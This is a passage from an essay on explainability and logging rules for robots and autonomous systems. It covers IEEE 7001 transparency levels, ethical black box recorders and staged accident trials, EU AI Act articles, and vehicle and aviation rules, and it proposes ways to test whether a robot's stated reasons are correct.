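Levels 1 and 2 provide general information, so the nurse still has to work out which of the listed reasons applies. Level 3 gives her the reason for this stop, and level 4 helps her form a mental model before anything happens. For example, Winfield and colleagues imagine the user of a care robot asking what it would do if she fell. They considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics in 2021, though MIRIAM was already answering operators' "why" questions about underwater vehicles.

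NextVac chooses only levels 1 and 2 for users because it expects the robot to have few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. But a robot with few behaviours can still have many reasons for each one. A nurse who saw a red light would know that the robot had stopped, but not whether she should mop the floor, open a door or call a technician. Level 3 would take little work to add to such a simple machine and would be useful several times a day.

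On the scale for investigators, level 1 requires a device that records the situation around the robot and can play it back. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements. At level 3 the log must follow an open or industry standard and include high-level decisions. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 requires the designers to supply tools for visualising the log. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, unlike on the scale for users. NextVac reaches only level 3, so its log would contain the decision to stop but not the reason. This is defensible for a simple robot, because an investigator could probably infer the reason from the sensor readings.

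For the other groups, nextVac makes the robot's sensors visible to bystanders and publishes what data it stores. It also gives certifiers a simulation and keeps audit trails that lawyers can examine.

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for only one group, so a robot with an ordinary user manual could qualify. Winfield and colleagues accept that claiming compliance without giving details would therefore be misleading, and want companies to state the level for each group. They suggest choosing the levels through an ethical risk assessment, which would normally set higher levels for machines that can hurt people.

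### What designers made of the levels

Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, asked people who build such systems about the user levels. They used the August 2021 draft and report that it did not change significantly for their purposes before publication. Of 40 survey respondents, 10 said they were likely to provide level 3 and 14 said the same of level 4.

The researchers then interviewed 22 of them, showing each one a scenario from the standard and one of the first three levels. Four found the level appropriate, eleven found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate. More than half thought the levels lacked information needed to implement them. One engineer could not say whether he had met level 1 without knowing who the users were and what they wanted to know. Another participant asked how detailed a level 3 explanation should be.

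The scenarios were about video moderation and credit scoring, so the results may not apply to robots, where "the most recent action" is usually easier to identify. Eighteen of the interviewees also did not use standards when designing what users see. Still, the engineer's complaint applies to the cleaning robot. The robot could answer the nurse's question with "I stopped for safety reasons" or "I stopped because there is liquid on the floor", and a designer cannot tell from the wording of level 3 which answer is good enough.

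### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield, who led the work on the 2021 paper, and Marina Jirotka had already proposed a recorder for robots in 2017. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* describes their proposal that the law should require all robots to carry a standard device that continuously logs internal state, key decisions and sensor data. They call it an ethical black box because they consider it unethical to do without one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) expresses the hope that the box would also record the robot's ethical reasoning, so that an investigator could discover exactly why the robot had made a wrong decision.

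*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for recording a robot's operation. Each record must contain the time and a checksum, a number used to detect whether the data have changed. Sensor readings, motor commands and camera images are optional, as is the field for a decision and its reason, so a robot could meet the draft standard with a log that contained no reasons.

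Data flow only from the robot to the box, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. According to the draft, the box will also help robots answer "Why did you just do that?", but as a footnote points out, a robot reading its own box would break the one-way rule. A separate explainer could avoid most of this conflict if it read a copy of the log, spoke to the user and had no connection to the controls.

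The RoboTIPS project tested the box in staged accidents. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that in July 2022 two investigators correctly worked out what part a Pepper care robot had played in a scene acted by five volunteers. In June 2023 investigators traced the misbehaviour of a child's robot dog in a scenario involving a software virus.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of a trial. A volunteer played Paul, a warehouse worker who wears a powered exoskeleton on his arms. Paul gets into a scuffle with his colleague Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on lifting boxes alone, against advice, until one falls on his face and knocks him out. Afterwards he says the exoskeleton stopped responding, but his manager thinks he was upset and made a wrong movement.

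The log supported Paul's account. It stored 12 values every second, and all of them dropped to zero when he fell, which the investigators took as proof that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had cut the power as part of the plan. The log also contained no arm movement at the time of the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but the investigators could not be confident because a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log.

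Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss. They also recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" signal to the log, because a row of zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed. They are right about this ambiguity, which makes the zeros weaker evidence than they claim. In this trial the investigators reached the correct conclusion partly because Paul's testimony supported it.

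The investigators also found the log hard to interpret and asked for a tool to plot or replay it, which investigator level 5 would provide. They thought they should have read the log before the interviews, but warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading because they record only part of what happened.

These trials show how an investigation could work, but not how much the box helps, because no second team investigated the same accident without it. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had co-written the project's framework for investigating robot accidents, although nobody briefed the investigators on the scenario in advance.

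### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and to supply instructions on its accuracy, limits and oversight. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

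Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. These abilities cover what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. The article also mentions the danger of automation bias. But neither Article 13 nor Article 14 expressly requires a machine to give the reason for an individual action. A provider might satisfy both with clear instructions, a good display and a stop button.

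Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the system's output and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The person must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer gives the explanation after the decision, so the machine itself need not explain anything.

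The right applies only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and credit. It excludes one listed area, critical infrastructure. As Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains, people have no right to an explanation when the system is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. If such a component cut off the heating in a district, the residents could not use Article 86 to find out why, even if the cold made them ill.

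AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, adds that Article 86 matters only where EU data protection law does not already provide a right to an explanation. It could still help a warehouse worker whose employer dismissed her based on a system that monitored her performance, but it would not help a colleague whom a robot knocked over, because nobody made a decision about him.

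Articles 12 to 14 do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Article 86* shows the Act as it stood on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

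### Cars and aircraft

Even after those dates, Articles 12 to 14 will not apply directly to AI used as a safety component of a car or an aircraft. These products remain under their own approval laws, and the Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

The existing rules for cars concentrate on records. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on certain roads until it asks the driver to take over. The car must record when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Some entries must also include a reason. The reason for a takeover request, for example, might be a system failure or a driver who has left the seat. These records help a court establish whether the car or the driver was in control, but they do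 not explain what the car mistook for an obstacle.

A broader UN regulation covering all kinds of automated driving systems is not yet in force. The UN forum for vehicle rules had scheduled a vote on it for June 2026, and regulations take effect about six months after adoption. The proposal relies heavily on a safety case, in which the manufacturer uses evidence to argue that its system is safe. This gives regulators general reasons to trust the system but does not explain a particular stop to a passenger.

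Aviation guidance focuses more on reasons. In 2024, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published a concept paper on machine learning. The paper defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Engineers and investigators need this information during development and after a flight, so the system has to record the necessary data. Pilots and controllers need explanations while they work. The paper's objectives include matching explanations to the urgency of the situation and letting users ask for more information.

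This is close to what the crew of Lion Air flight 610 lacked, but the guidance would not have covered MCAS, which did not use machine learning. The guidance is also not binding. In November 2025 EASA took a first step towards formal rules by consulting on Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

| Rule | Recipient | Content | Timing | Type |
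|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001, user level 3 (voluntary) | User | Answer to "why did you just do that?" | On request, after the action | Reason for one action |
| IEEE 7001, investigator level 4 (voluntary) | Accident investigator | Log of data, decisions and reasons | After an accident | Record that includes reasons |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer | Instructions and interpretable output | Before and during use | General information |
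| AI Act, Article 14 | Person overseeing the system | Means to understand, override and stop it | During use | General information and control |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | After the decision | Reason for one decision |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Authorities and others with access under national law | Times of key events, some with coded reasons | After an incident | Record |
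| EASA concept paper (guidance) | Pilots and controllers; engineers and investigators | Explanations of results; recorded data | During operation; afterwards | Reasons and records |

### When a record is enough

A recorder was enough to clear Paul, or would have been with a heartbeat signal, because the investigators needed only one fact, had time to look for it and could question the manufacturer. Without the log, the manager's theory about Paul's nerves might have prevailed. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites research on "moral crumple zones", in which operators take the blame for errors not entirely under their control. A record is good protection against such blame.

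The record has to be the right kind, though. An aircraft's recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, according to the 2020 paper, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* says that simple event recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. The Cruise car had stored much more, so engineers could discover that it had registered a side impact. The companies in the IEEE's account often shared their data voluntarily. A rule that requires a recorder but gives nobody a right to its contents would still let the company decide whether to share them.

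A fictional case in the 2020 paper shows a limit of keeping records. Rose, an elderly woman with a care robot, falls in her kitchen, and the robot doesn't raise the alarm. The log shows that the robot had been losing its connection to the home's central hub, which it needed to detect falls, and that it had said so aloud several times and asked for help. Rose probably did not understand the problem, so no one acted until a neighbour found her on the floor.

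The investigators can use the log to recommend a backup connection for future users like Rose, but it did not help Rose herself. A rule that only required the robot to explain its faults to its user would not have helped her either, because the robot had already done that. The investigators recommend that it send the message to a maintenance engineer instead. A useful rule would therefore have to specify who needs the explanation and what that person can do with it. The nurse outside the ward is in a similar position to Rose, since she needs the reason while the robot is still blocking the door.

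### Testing whether a reason is correct

The most common criticism of these rules is that they are vague. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis of the AI Act by Walke and others, which concluded that its requirements are so abstract that it is hard to derive specific measures of explainability from them. The phrase "clear and meaningful" in Article 86 is similarly vague. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, offers one way to make it more precise in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), where it insists that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. That would rule out an answer such as "the system assessed your data", but it would not establish whether a more specific answer was true.

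IEEE 7001 is more concrete about features but has no measure of correctness either. An assessor can easily confirm that the cleaning robot answers "why" questions, but has no procedure for checking that the answers are honest, as the definition requires. Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters disagreed about whether people should get a plain log or an explanation, because an explanation is the system's own interpretation and may introduce errors. The drafters also worried that explanations could make users overconfident.

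One reply is that a broad standard has to be vague because it covers everything from toys to medical software. The drafters expect narrower standards to follow for areas such as vehicles or healthcare. Leue and colleagues want to supply the missing detail with requirements that an auditor could certify. Their nine general requirements include that explanations be provably correct, suit the recipient and arrive at the right time. But they call the list "very high-level" and incomplete, and it contains no test or pass mark.

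Such a test is possible for a simple robot. A certifier could stop the cleaning robot 200 times in a simulator, using known causes such as a spill, a closed door or a jammed wheel, sometimes two at once. After each stop, she would ask the robot why it had stopped. To pass, the robot might have to name every cause in at least 198 cases and never name one that was absent. A second test could check whether nurses who hear the answers choose the right remedy. Testing a car on public roads this way would be much harder because nobody can list all the causes in advance, but a certifier could still test the common ones and some of the dangerous ones.

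### Secrets and liability

A company can rarely justify withholding the reason for a single action as a trade secret, because a competitor learns almost nothing from "I stopped because there is liquid on the floor." The trade secrecy objection is stronger when certifiers need the source code, as they may at the higher IEEE levels, or when people want to know how a system weighs its evidence. Confidential review can address much of this concern. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check (C-203/22), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

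Security and privacy are better reasons to withhold information. Winfield and colleagues note that secrecy is often the first line of defence against attackers. They also note that a robot teddy bear's explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it.

Liability is more difficult because it gives companies a reason to choose wording that protects them. Suppose the cleaning robot trips a patient. "I did not detect her" could help her win a claim, while "She stepped into my path" puts the blame on her, and both might be true. A company that writes its own templates will be tempted to use the second. Aviation reduces this temptation by separating safety investigations from questions of blame. Winfield and colleagues explain that information from a major accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims.

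That arrangement encourages candour but does little for an injured patient who needs evidence. IEEE 7001 addresses this need by including lawyers and expert witnesses among its groups. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, also helps such patients. It lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. This gives companies more reason to disclose evidence, but they can still offer a flattering explanation along with the data.

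The best defence against that is a log that the explainer cannot alter. If the robot says that the patient stepped into its path, an investigator can check the sensor readings to see how long she had been standing there. This is a good reason to keep the one-way rule of the ethical black box, even though it makes answers to "why" questions harder to implement. A regulator who requires explanations should also require the underlying records, and give someone other than the manufacturer the right to compare the two.
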